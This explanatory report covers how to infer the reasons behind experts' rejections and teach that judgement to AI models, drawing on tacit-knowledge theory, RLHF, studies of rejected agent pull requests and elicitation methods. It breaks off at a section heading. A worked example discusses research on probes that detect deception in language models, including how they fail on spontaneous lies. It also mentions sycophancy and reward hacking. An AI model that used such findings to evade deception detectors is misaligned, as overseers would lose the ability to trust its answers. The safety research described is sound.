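# Inferring why experts reject an approach and teaching that judgement to AI models

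## Rejected approaches and the judgement behind them

Experts in many fields judge proposed ways of solving a problem before anyone has carried them out. A software maintainer turns down a code change, an editor declines a manuscript, and a medicinal chemist removes a molecule from the list for synthesis. Here, an *approach* means any such proposal. Experts often reach a verdict faster than they explain it, and sometimes they just say "this won't work" and move on without explaining.

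AI developers want language models to acquire this kind of judgement because they now propose research plans, write code and review each other's work. To teach the judgement, someone first has to find out what it was based on, a problem that psychologists and knowledge engineers faced long before language models existed.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but the research around it is real. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task over many steps, has to propose research on deception in language models. It suggests telling a model to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, and recording the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each answer. The agent would then train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to separate the false answers from the true ones based on those numbers, and use it as a lie detector. A senior researcher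 reads the proposal and replies only that it will not work.

The researcher could have had any of four things in mind:

- The probe may detect the instruction to lie and not the lie.
- Lying on instruction may differ, inside the model, from lying that a model chooses.
- The compute (processor time) would cost too much.
- The result would change no decision.

The *stated reason* is the explanation an expert gives for a rejection, and here the expert gives almost none. The *operative reason* is the feature of the approach that led the expert to reject it. The agent needs to know the operative reason because each of the four candidate reasons calls for a different next proposal.

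Suppose the worry was about the instructions in the proposed data. Every false answer follows an instruction to lie and every true answer follows an instruction to be honest, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of confound affects probe scores in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and ran earlier researchers' probes on the answers. A score of 1 means the probe separated true from false answers perfectly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranked them exactly backwards. One probe, trained on data from instructions to be honest or deceptive, scored 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true and false answers came with different instructions. It scored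 0.33, worse than chance, when both answers followed the same role-play instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed the problem by training a new probe on plain factual statements and on questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. They labelled every answer by whether it was correct, regardless of the instructions. The new probe scored 0.98 on the same test. If this was the reason for the rejection, the agent should keep the probe and change the training data to include cases where obeying instructions means answering wrongly.

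Experts could disagree about how serious the objection is. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the choice of instruction and 2.5% to the training data, and takes this as a sign that probes detect the *intent* to deceive, as a lie detector should. But the 70.6% figure doesn't separate the intent to deceive from an order to deceive. The test with a shared instruction comes closer to separating them, and most of the earlier probes did worse on it.

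A researcher who doubted that instructed lies resemble uninstructed ones would reject the repair, since it only adds more instructed lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave one model scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed data distinguished honest from deceptive responses in these scenarios with 89% balanced accuracy, compared with 93% for a probe trained on uninstructed data. The instructed data worked much less well for identifying the type of deception, with the probe correctly classifying 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a wider gap. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of a smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of a larger model's,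 though the missed lies were subtle. The strength of the objection seems to depend on the kind of lie. The lesson for the agent is to collect different lies, which is harder than relabelling. Luikham's model fabricated so rarely without instruction that one of the tests had to rely on a small number of scenarios.

If the study was rejected because of its cost, nothing follows about deception. The agent should propose the same study on a smaller model or with fewer examples. Von Klinski and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because they lacked computing power. This lesson also stops applying once the budget grows.

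An objection about decisions differs from the others because improving the probe doesn't answer it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a working detector could raise an alert during safety tests or in deployment, or help developers train models to deceive less. A probe that has proved reliable only on lies the model was told to tell may be useful for none of these purposes, since whoever gave the instruction already knows the answer is false. The next proposal should then start from a decision that someone has to make, and it may not involve probes. For example, Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them) from behaviour alone.

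An agent that guesses the wrong reason might halve the cost of a study with broken data, or build clean data for a question nobody needs answered. It might also conclude that this researcher dislikes probes. The word "probe" would then be a *surface cue*, a feature that appeared alongside the real reason in past cases. The agent would make the same mistake as a probe that detects the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself.

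### What an expert cannot say and what an expert did not say

The researcher may have given no reason because they could not put one into words. *Tacit knowledge*, an idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what a person can use in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a familiar face. People recognise a friend at a glance, yet any description they could give would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time built likenesses from a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, but the resulting picture still served as only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film that showed him walking.

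Polanyi explains this by saying that we can know a thing either by attending to it or by relying on it while attending to something else. A person who recognises a friend relies on the features while attending to the face. Polanyi holds that nobody can do both with the same feature at once, so a detail stops working as a clue once someone attends to it. He thinks medical diagnosis works the same way, which is why students have to learn it at the bedside as well as from textbooks. Judging a research proposal could easily be another such case. A researcher might see that a plan is bad, then check it line by line for the fault and find that each line looks harmless.

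Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and Polanyi grants that this helps in training, though learners who have mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them. He also cites experiments in which people described their own knowledge wrongly. They learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables and acted on that knowledge, but named the wrong syllables when questioned.

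The term has kept roughly this meaning. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, contrast explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or rules, with tacit knowledge, which is tied to a person's experience and context. AI safety researchers call one part of tacit knowledge *research taste*. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum many of them use, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

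Experts can also leave knowledge unstated for more ordinary reasons. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied why Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Moscow team's measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Collins counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in writing, and divides it into five kinds. Concealed knowledge is left out because its owner wants to keep a trick of the trade secret or because the journal has no room. Mismatched salience means that the expert does not realise what the other party needs to hear, and the other party does not know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge has to be conveyed by pointing or showing. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed. Uncognised knowledge consists of abilities that people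 exercise without knowing how, such as forming a sentence in their native language.

An expert might give only a one-line rejection for several reasons. One researcher may have a clear reason but forty proposals to read and no time to type it, and a single question would bring it out. Another may think it too obvious to mention that the instruction to lie gives away the label, and an agent that hasn't thought of this won't ask about it. Both could state their reason in a sentence. A third has seen many probing studies fail, thinks this one resembles them, and has nothing to add. Pressing that researcher for an explanation risks getting one that isn't the real reason, and a pattern in their verdicts on many proposals may be better evidence.

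### How a judgement reaches a model

Developers can give a model a reason, or a record of choices, in several ways. The simplest is the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers, which can include standing instructions. The researcher's objection could be one of these instructions, such as "check whether the instruction alone gives away the label". Unlike prompting, *fine-tuning* changes the model's parameters, by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the most basic form of fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers piece by piece.

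In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from *preference pairs*, each made up of two candidate answers to the same task, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researcher's reply yields a pair only if the researcher prefers another proposal for the same task.

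From many such pairs developers can train a *reward model*, which gives any candidate a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen candidate scores *c* and the rejected one scores *r*, the probability that a person prefers the chosen one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − r)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores and has no term for *why* the person chose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole process of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model, and then training the language model against its scores.

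A *rubric* restores the reasons as a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a candidate. In the scheme that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a language model marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the total weight of the desirable criteria the candidate meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with negative weights counted as positive. An invented rubric for the agent might give 3 points for using lies that nobody ordered and 2 for keeping truth and obedience apart, with a weight of −1 for exceeding the compute budget. A proposal that stays within budget and keeps truth and obedience apart, but still relies on ordered lies, scores (2 + 1) / 6, or 0.5.

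The model that does the marking is an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare candidates. These prompts can be quite specific. For example, Lambert reprints one with instructions to ignore the order and length of the two answers. A judge can also replace people in producing preference pairs, which makes the pairs cheaper but passes on the judge's mistakes.

### Where no automatic check exists

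Much of this would be unnecessary if a program could check the result. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or code comes with tests, developers can reward the model directly for being right, and it can learn by trial and error which approaches fail. Lambert recounts that RLHF arose for problems whose goal is hard to specify.

Much AI safety research is of that sort. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of experts' choices between safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) observe that work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and that detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of such attribution with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may mean to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door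 opened. To tell which, one would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. It is similarly unclear whether a model that plays a liar on request is being deceptive. Without examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, researchers cannot tell how well a detector works.

Even running the rejected experiment might not show whether the senior researcher was right. The probe could score 0.99 on lies the model was told to tell, and the objection about lies it chooses to tell would still stand. That leaves expert judgement as one of the few signals to train on. Baig and colleagues argue that automating safety research will require models that perform well on such hard-to-verify tasks. Choosing among proposals is a sensible place to start, since a poor initial choice of direction can waste a lot of time.

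### From a rejection to a tested model

According to Cho and colleagues, older methods for capturing expertise had two stages. The first, elicitation, was getting the expert to reveal the basis of a judgement. The second, representation, was writing the result down as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules. Teaching a model requires more than these two stages.

Someone first has to record the rejection, the proposal as the researcher saw it, and circumstances such as the budget. An interviewer can then ask the researcher for the reason. If the researcher can't give one, someone has to infer it from the researcher's other verdicts. Either way, the reason is a hypothesis, and someone has to check separately whether it led the researcher to reject the proposal and whether it is a good reason. A *contrast case*, the same proposal with one thing changed, helps with the first check. For example,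 if the researcher still says no when the computing time is free, cost alone does not explain the rejection.

Once a reason passes both checks, the developer can encode it as a line in a prompt, as criteria in a rubric, or through preference pairs in which that reason decides which response is better. The last stage is to test the model on new proposals. Some of these should be cases where the surface cue and the reason lead to opposite verdicts, such as a sound study that uses a probe, and a study without a probe in which the instruction again gives the answer away.

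## What a rejection leaves out

Open-source software projects keep a public record of proposed changes, so they are a good place to check how much information a recorded rejection contains. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a *pull request*. The project's maintainers can comment on it, and they either merge it into the code or close it. AIDev, a collection that several research teams have used, holds 932,791 pull requests by AI coding agents from the first seven months of 2025.

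### Closed without comment

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. Two annotators independently read the discussion under each pull request to find the main reason for rejection, then discussed any disagreements. They found no explanation for 67.9% of the pull requests. The share was only slightly higher for agents (69.0%) than for people (62.4%). It varied more between agents, from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

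In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 unmerged bug fixes by four agents and found no clear reason for rejection in 151 of them (49.3%), although bug fixes might be expected to have clearer technical grounds. The reasons they did find were not always obvious. Two of the researchers labelled every case independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.605, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The third had to settle 93 cases.

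Other samples give lower figures. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 38.8% of rejected security-related pull requests had no explanation. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found no visible rationale for 33.1% of 353 rejections, even though they had excluded pull requests without human comments.

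A maintainer who rejects a pull request without comment may still have a reason. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value machine-generated work. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged ones within about six hours. They gave no reason in 439 of the 1,779 cases still online, which is about a quarter, although the paper's text calls it a majority. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, though they allow that some projects may have a policy of not answering such contributors, or may discuss them in private. In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated. That could be expert pattern recognition of the kind Polanyi described or a reaction to a surface cue, and we can't tell which from the comment.

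### Rejections that do not concern the approach

When a rejection has a documented reason, that reason is usually something other than the approach. The table includes the two studies above that sorted reasons finely enough to compare, and a third, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), which covers 562 rejected pull requests. All figures are for agent-written changes.

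| Study | Rejected changes | No reason found | Inactive, duplicated or replaced | Closest category to a faulty approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69.0% | 16.7% | 0.9% (poor design) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% | 23.2% | 2.6% (wrong approach) |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 40.6% (no human engaged with the change) | 25.3% (duplicates only) | 3.4% (incorrect implementation) |

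The 0.9% amounts to about five pull requests. Adding every change that maintainers found too large, too complex, buggy, worthless or of no interest to the project raises it only to 5.5%. The studies all drew on AIDev, so their samples may overlap. The agents of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, so the mix of reasons has probably shifted. But the pattern long predates coding agents. Nakashima and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 350 unmerged pull requests in which coordination and communication problems mattered more than defects in the code.

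The categories are also less distinct than they look in the table. Abujadallah and colleagues use "wrong approach" for cases where someone solved the bug in another way, and their example is a maintainer telling Copilot that they "went a different way". That comment shows that the maintainer chose another approach, but not what was wrong with the agent's. Conversely, a pull request counted as replaced may have been replaced *because* its design was poor.

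Project policy accounts for another large group of rejections. In the slop collection, maintainers closed 141 pull requests for breaking the project's rules on AI and 88 for ignoring its contribution guidelines. They closed 82 because of the author's profile, for example a new account that had opened many pull requests in a short time. They might well have accepted the same code from a known contributor. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

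Peralta and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown for training a model on these decisions. Two annotators coded each of their 353 rejections, with a kappa of about 0.90. Of these rejections, 35.7% involved a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, including duplication, inactivity and submission to the wrong place. The remaining 33.1% had no visible rationale. Clear failures made up 47.8% of the rejections for Codex but 24.2% for Devin, so the two agents' raw rejection rates measure different things.

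Merges are unreliable labels too. Of 364 merged pull requests in the same study, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer's own commits. When the reviewer added commits, the accepted code is partly human work but is recorded as the agent's. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

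If a developer built preference pairs from this record, with merged changes as "chosen" and closed ones as "rejected", some of the rejections would be false. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and the reward model would be trained on each of those closures as if a maintainer had rejected the code. Filtering helps somewhat. Nakashima and colleagues tried discarding pull requests that their own authors had closed within a week. This rule had a macro-averaged F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, of 69.0%, so it still discards some explained rejections and keeps many unexplained ones. Peralta and colleagues recommend marking a case as uncertain when the evidence is missing, which seems right, even though it shrinks the dataset considerably.

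### Abandoned paths in science

In science, unlike in software projects, the rejected proposal itself often disappears. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments from a US programme that had vetted every proposal, so they knew about the unpublished studies too. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, reports that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. Lee also cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome.

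Lee's explanation of where expert judgement comes from fits the senior researcher in the invented example. Experienced scientists get a sense of which directions are dead ends from failed attempts, both their own and those they hear about from colleagues, and they pass it on through mentoring and conversation. *Hypothesis*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, points out that even a published result is a polished argument that omits the changes of direction that led to it, which leaves students dependent on having the right mentor.

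A language model learns largely from published text. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that a literature filtered for success cannot teach a model how and when to abandon a hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong if the model can also run experiments and learn from its own failures. But those failures would not show it which experiments an experienced researcher would have declined to run, which is the judgement this report is about. Even studies of unpublished results miss ideas that were dropped without being tried, because those studies start from experiments that took place.

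*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping this material by publishing a tree of the whole project, with its questions, decisions, experiments and dead ends. The entry for each dead end would give the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. The paper describes every rejection along the way as a preference signal about what good research is. Researchers who work with a coding agent already type much of this into the conversation, so software could extract it without extra writing on their part. On five open-ended research tasks, records of past failures helped agents make progress faster, but they could also stop a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried. An agent that reads "this failed" without the reason can't tell when the failure no longer applies, for instance because the budget has grown.

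### Inferring the reason from the verdict

The agent in the invented example has no such record. It has a proposal for a lie-detecting probe, a reply that the study will not work, and four candidate reasons. Bayes' rule shows how much it can learn from the reply:

P(reason | verdict) ∝ P(verdict | reason) × P(reason)

P(reason) is the *prior*, the probability the agent gives to a reason before it sees the verdict. P(verdict | reason) is the *likelihood*, the probability of this verdict if that reason is the actual one. The agent multiplies the two for each reason, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

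Suppose that, before the researcher responds, the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the worry that the probe detects the instruction to lie, 0.3 to the worry that instructed lies differ from chosen ones, 0.2 to cost and 0.1 to the objection that the result would change no decision. Suppose also that any of these would lead the researcher to reject the proposal with probability 0.95. After a rejection, the agent multiplies each starting probability by 0.95, which gives 0.38, 0.285, 0.19 and 0.095. Dividing these by their sum, 0.95, returns the starting probabilities. The agent has learned that the researcher dislikes the proposal, but not why.

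The way a researcher rejects a proposal can still hint at the reason. If this researcher usually answers an expensive proposal with "make it smaller", a flat refusal is less likely when cost is the reason. If the probability of a flat refusal is 0.5 when cost is the reason and 1 when it is any of the others, then seeing one lowers the probability that cost is the reason from 0.2 to 0.11. The agent can make this inference only if it knows the researcher's habits.

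Setting the priors by counting the reasons given in past rejections could mislead an agent, and the pull-request studies show why. Maintainers may find it easier to point to a failing test than to explain their unease about a design. If so, failing tests are over-represented among the rejections that come with an explanation. An agent that took its priors from those rejections would assign too little probability to the reasons that experts find hardest to express, and a rejection with no explanation would not correct this.

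### How a contrast case helps

The agent can learn more by changing the proposal and asking again. It adds a control in which the true and false answers in the data follow the same instruction, so the instruction can no longer predict the label. Everything else stays the same: the lies are still instructed, the cost is unchanged, and no decision depends on the result. Suppose the researcher would accept this version with probability 0.9 if the worry about the instruction was the reason for the rejection, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

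If the researcher accepts, the worry about the instruction gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the other three reasons together get 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The probability that the worry about the instruction was the reason rises to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. A second refusal would also be informative, as the table shows (figures rounded).

| Candidate reason | Before the control | If the researcher accepts it | If the researcher rejects it |
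|---|---|---|---|
| The probe detects the instruction | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Instructed lies differ from chosen ones | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| The study costs too much | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| The result changes no decision | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the researcher's answer is under one reason than under another. Here the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. If the researcher were less consistent, accepting with probability 0.7 in the one case and 0.3 in the other, acceptance would raise the probability of the leading reason only to 0.61.

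It also matters that the agent changed only one thing. If it had added both the control and lies that the model chose to tell, the researcher would probably have accepted the new version under either of the two leading reasons. The probabilities of those reasons would then be 0.55 and 0.41, still in their original ratio of four to three, so the acceptance wouldn't have helped the agent tell which reason was right. A control that doubled the computing bill could instead make a refusal misleading, because the researcher might reject the new version over its cost even if the control had answered their original worry.

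Statisticians measure how useful a question is likely to be by its *expected information gain*. This is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), minus the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden fact were already known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to help language models choose questions in the guessing game Twenty Questions. In its illustration, the player has to identify a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80, because the candidates divide evenly and each has a clear answer. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.01, because although the player can't predict the answer, they would be almost as unsure of it after learning who the person was.

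By this measure, the agent's control provides about 0.51 bits of information, compared with the 1.85 bits of uncertainty the agent began with. A version that fixed only the fourth problem, by tying the study to a real decision, would provide 0.21 bits, because the agent already considers that reason unlikely. Like the question about metal, a vaguely "improved" proposal provides no information if the researcher would accept it half the time whatever the reason for the original rejection.

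The full BED-LLM method picks the question with the highest expected information gain at each turn and discards candidates that contradict earlier answers. It raised the models' success rate at the game by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting them to ask questions. People may reason similarly. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models players of Zendo, a game in which they build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule, as picking the arrangement that promises the most information. After the expert rejects a control, the agent's leading candidate, at 0.47, is the difference between instructed and chosen lies, so the next contrast case should address that difference. An expert's patience limits how many such cases the agent can try, so it should choose them carefully.

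### When the true reason is not on the list

The calculation assumed that one of the four reasons is correct. Suppose instead that the researcher knows another team has already run the study, which is plausible because duplication was common among the pull requests. When the researcher rejects the control, the agent shifts its probability to the three remaining reasons because the calculation includes no others. It might then spend weeks on an unnecessary study, collecting lies that a model chose to tell.

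Comparing the explanations on a list can produce near-certainty about one of them even when all of them are bad. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. That result is 3.2 million times more likely in a careless kitchen than in a careful one. But even in a careless kitchen it would happen only about three times in 10,000, so the inspector sensibly begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

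Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed the same problem in robotics in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, but the robot's hypotheses don't include distance from the table, so it attributes the push to something else. They had the robot estimate how well each hypothesis explained the push and treat a poor fit under all of them as a sign that something was missing.

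The agent could apply the same check. Suppose it tries four contrast cases, each repairing one of the four problems, and the researcher rejects them all. Each reason on the list predicted one acceptance and three rejections, so the likelihood of four rejections under each is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.07. Because the likelihoods are equal, the probabilities return to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities alone would not warn the agent, but the low likelihood suggests that either the true reason is missing from the list, or the researcher has two objections and repairing only one will never be enough. A version with both repairs could reveal whether there are two objections.

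One remedy is to put "something else" on the list from the start, with a prior of 0.1, and scale the other priors down to make room. An unlisted problem would remain in all four repaired versions, so we can assume the researcher would reject each of them with probability 0.9. After four rejections, the probability of "something else" would have risen from 0.1 to 0.5. These figures are partly guesswork, because no specific predictions follow from a hypothesis defined only as "none of the above", so Wenmackers and Romeijn represent it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.

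A single surprising answer won't settle whether a system is missing a hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues warn that the system can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially when it has many hypotheses to choose from, and that only more input will expose the error. People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some diagrams left out causes that others included, and people were largely insensitive to the omissions, even though every diagram had a branch for "all other problems".

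Once someone thinks of the missing reason, the rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn propose gives it a probability taken from "something else" and keeps the old hypotheses in the same proportions to each other. The agent can then check the new reason against all the rejections it has already collected, just as the inspector can suspect her strips without ordering more dishes. But a contrast case only tests reasons that somebody has already thought of. The researcher may be able to supply the missing one if asked the right question.

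## Asking experts why they rejected something

In the 1980s, programmers built *expert systems*, programs meant to reach a specialist's conclusions by applying if-then rules. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into rules. These interviews delayed the work, a problem people in the field called the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, attributes it to experts who were unavailable, unwilling, or unable to put all their relevant knowledge into words. Cho and colleagues note that somebody also has to analyse and organise the answers before anyone else can learn from them.

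Knowledge can be lost even when the expert is patient and articulate. In Richards's account, experts may have a private model of how they solve problems, they put some of it into words, and the engineer builds another model from those words. The private model may not match how the expert works, the words may omit parts of it, and the engineer may misread the words. An agent that asks the senior researcher "why won't it work?" and writes down the answer runs all of these risks.

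### Thinking aloud

An interviewer can avoid relying on experts' theories about their own thinking by recording the thinking as it happens. In a *think-aloud protocol*, the researcher would read the lie-detector proposal and say whatever came to mind, while the interviewer recorded it and spoke only to break a long silence. The usual instructions, given in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, are to report everything and not to interpret or analyse your thinking. Suppose the researcher reads steadily up to the description of the data, then says "honest prompt for the honest ones, and then... oh." The researcher hasn't given a reason, but the agent can tell from the recording which paragraph to look at.

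The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the method, distinguished voicing one's thoughts from explaining them. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies, which *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises, supports the distinction. On average, people who only voiced their thoughts did as well on their tasks as people who worked in silence, though they tended to take longer. People who also had to explain their thinking did better than the silent group. So asking for explanations can change the judgement the interviewer wants to study. A researcher who has to justify each reaction may read more carefully than usual and find a fault that played no part in the original ten-second verdict.

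*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians who thought aloud while making diagnoses, acknowledges that people can report only the thoughts they attend to. A transcript may therefore omit anything that happens automatically, including much of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The physicians might also have adjusted what they said because an experimenter was listening. And thinking aloud can't recover the reasoning behind a verdict the expert has already given, so the agent would need to ask the researcher to think aloud while reading another proposal.

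### Going back over a real case

The *critical decision method* starts from a past decision. Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while working with commanders at the scene of fires, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The expert and the interviewer pick a real, unusual incident, and the interviewer goes through it using prepared questions called probes. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) list what the probes are meant to elicit, including the critical cues, the basis on which the expert told similar-looking things apart, and how typical the situation seemed.

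This method may suit a researcher who has seen many probing studies fail and says they have nothing to add. They may have no rule to offer, but they can probably remember a particular study that failed. The interviewer could ask when they first suspected it was in trouble, what they had noticed by then, and what a beginner would have missed. Their answers form a story that records each cue at the moment it mattered. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes a project that used the method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, a task fairly close to reviewing code.

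Psychologists class this method as a form of *cognitive task analysis*, a family of semi-structured techniques for finding out what knowledge a skilled job requires. *Expert Mind* (2026) mentions its use in aviation, military operations and nuclear energy. The interviews depend on memory, and unusual incidents may reveal little about routine rejections. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* notes that other case-based interviews can use typical cases instead. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complains that the two key publications on the method give little guidance on how to analyse the interviews, so two analysts could take different reasons from the same story.

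### Comparing proposals three at a time

The *repertory grid* relies less on the interviewer's vocabulary and more on the expert's. It comes from the psychologist George Kelly, whose personal construct theory holds that people make sense of the world through their own contrasts. The interviewer shows the expert three items and asks how two are alike and differ from the third. In *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues consider the theory a plausible foundation for knowledge acquisition but think software builders had used only a fraction of it.

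Suppose the agent shows the researcher three proposals: the lie-detector proposal, a plan to survey users about whether they trust a chatbot, and a plan to test whether a model flatters people who disagree with it. The researcher says that in the first two "you know what you'll get before you start", whereas the third could surprise you. This gives the agent a contrast it would not have thought of. It asks the researcher to rate a dozen other proposals on that contrast, then repeats the process with three different proposals. The ratings form a grid, with a row for each contrast and a column for each proposal.

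The researcher never has to explain a rejection, which makes the method attractive when explanations are unreliable. But a real contrast may have nothing to do with the verdict. For example, the researcher might observe that two of the proposals came from the same laboratory. To find the contrasts that matter, the agent has to check which rows of the grid match the researcher's decisions, and with a dozen proposals some will match by chance.

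"You know what you'll get" is also too vague to act on. *Laddering*, by Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, studied a follow-up technique derived from the grid that uses structured questions to build a hierarchy of concepts. Asking "how can you tell?" moves down the hierarchy to something more specific, and asking "why does that matter?" moves up. Moving down is more useful for the agent. It might lead from "you know what you'll get" to "the instruction gives away the label".

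### How the methods compare

Interviewers had many methods to choose from but few measurements of how well they worked. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues tested four methods on two classification tasks, with eight experts for each task. The methods were a structured interview, the analysis of think-aloud protocols, a laddered grid, and a card sort, in which the expert arranges cards into groups. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, despite being in common use. This is a good reason not to start with thinking aloud when an expert has little time, though a slow method could still catch something that the faster ones miss.

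Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested methods with experts on lighting for industrial inspection. In one condition, "twenty questions", the expert asked for information and the knowledge engineers worked out rules from what the expert wanted to know. The agent could try this by giving the senior researcher only a title and letting them ask for the rest. A researcher who first asks "what did you tell the model to do?" reveals a good deal about their likely objection without having to explain anything.

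These studies don't establish which method to use for a given kind of judgement. Nicholson (1992) noted in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems* that writers had offered conjectures about this but few had tested them.

### Ripple-down rules

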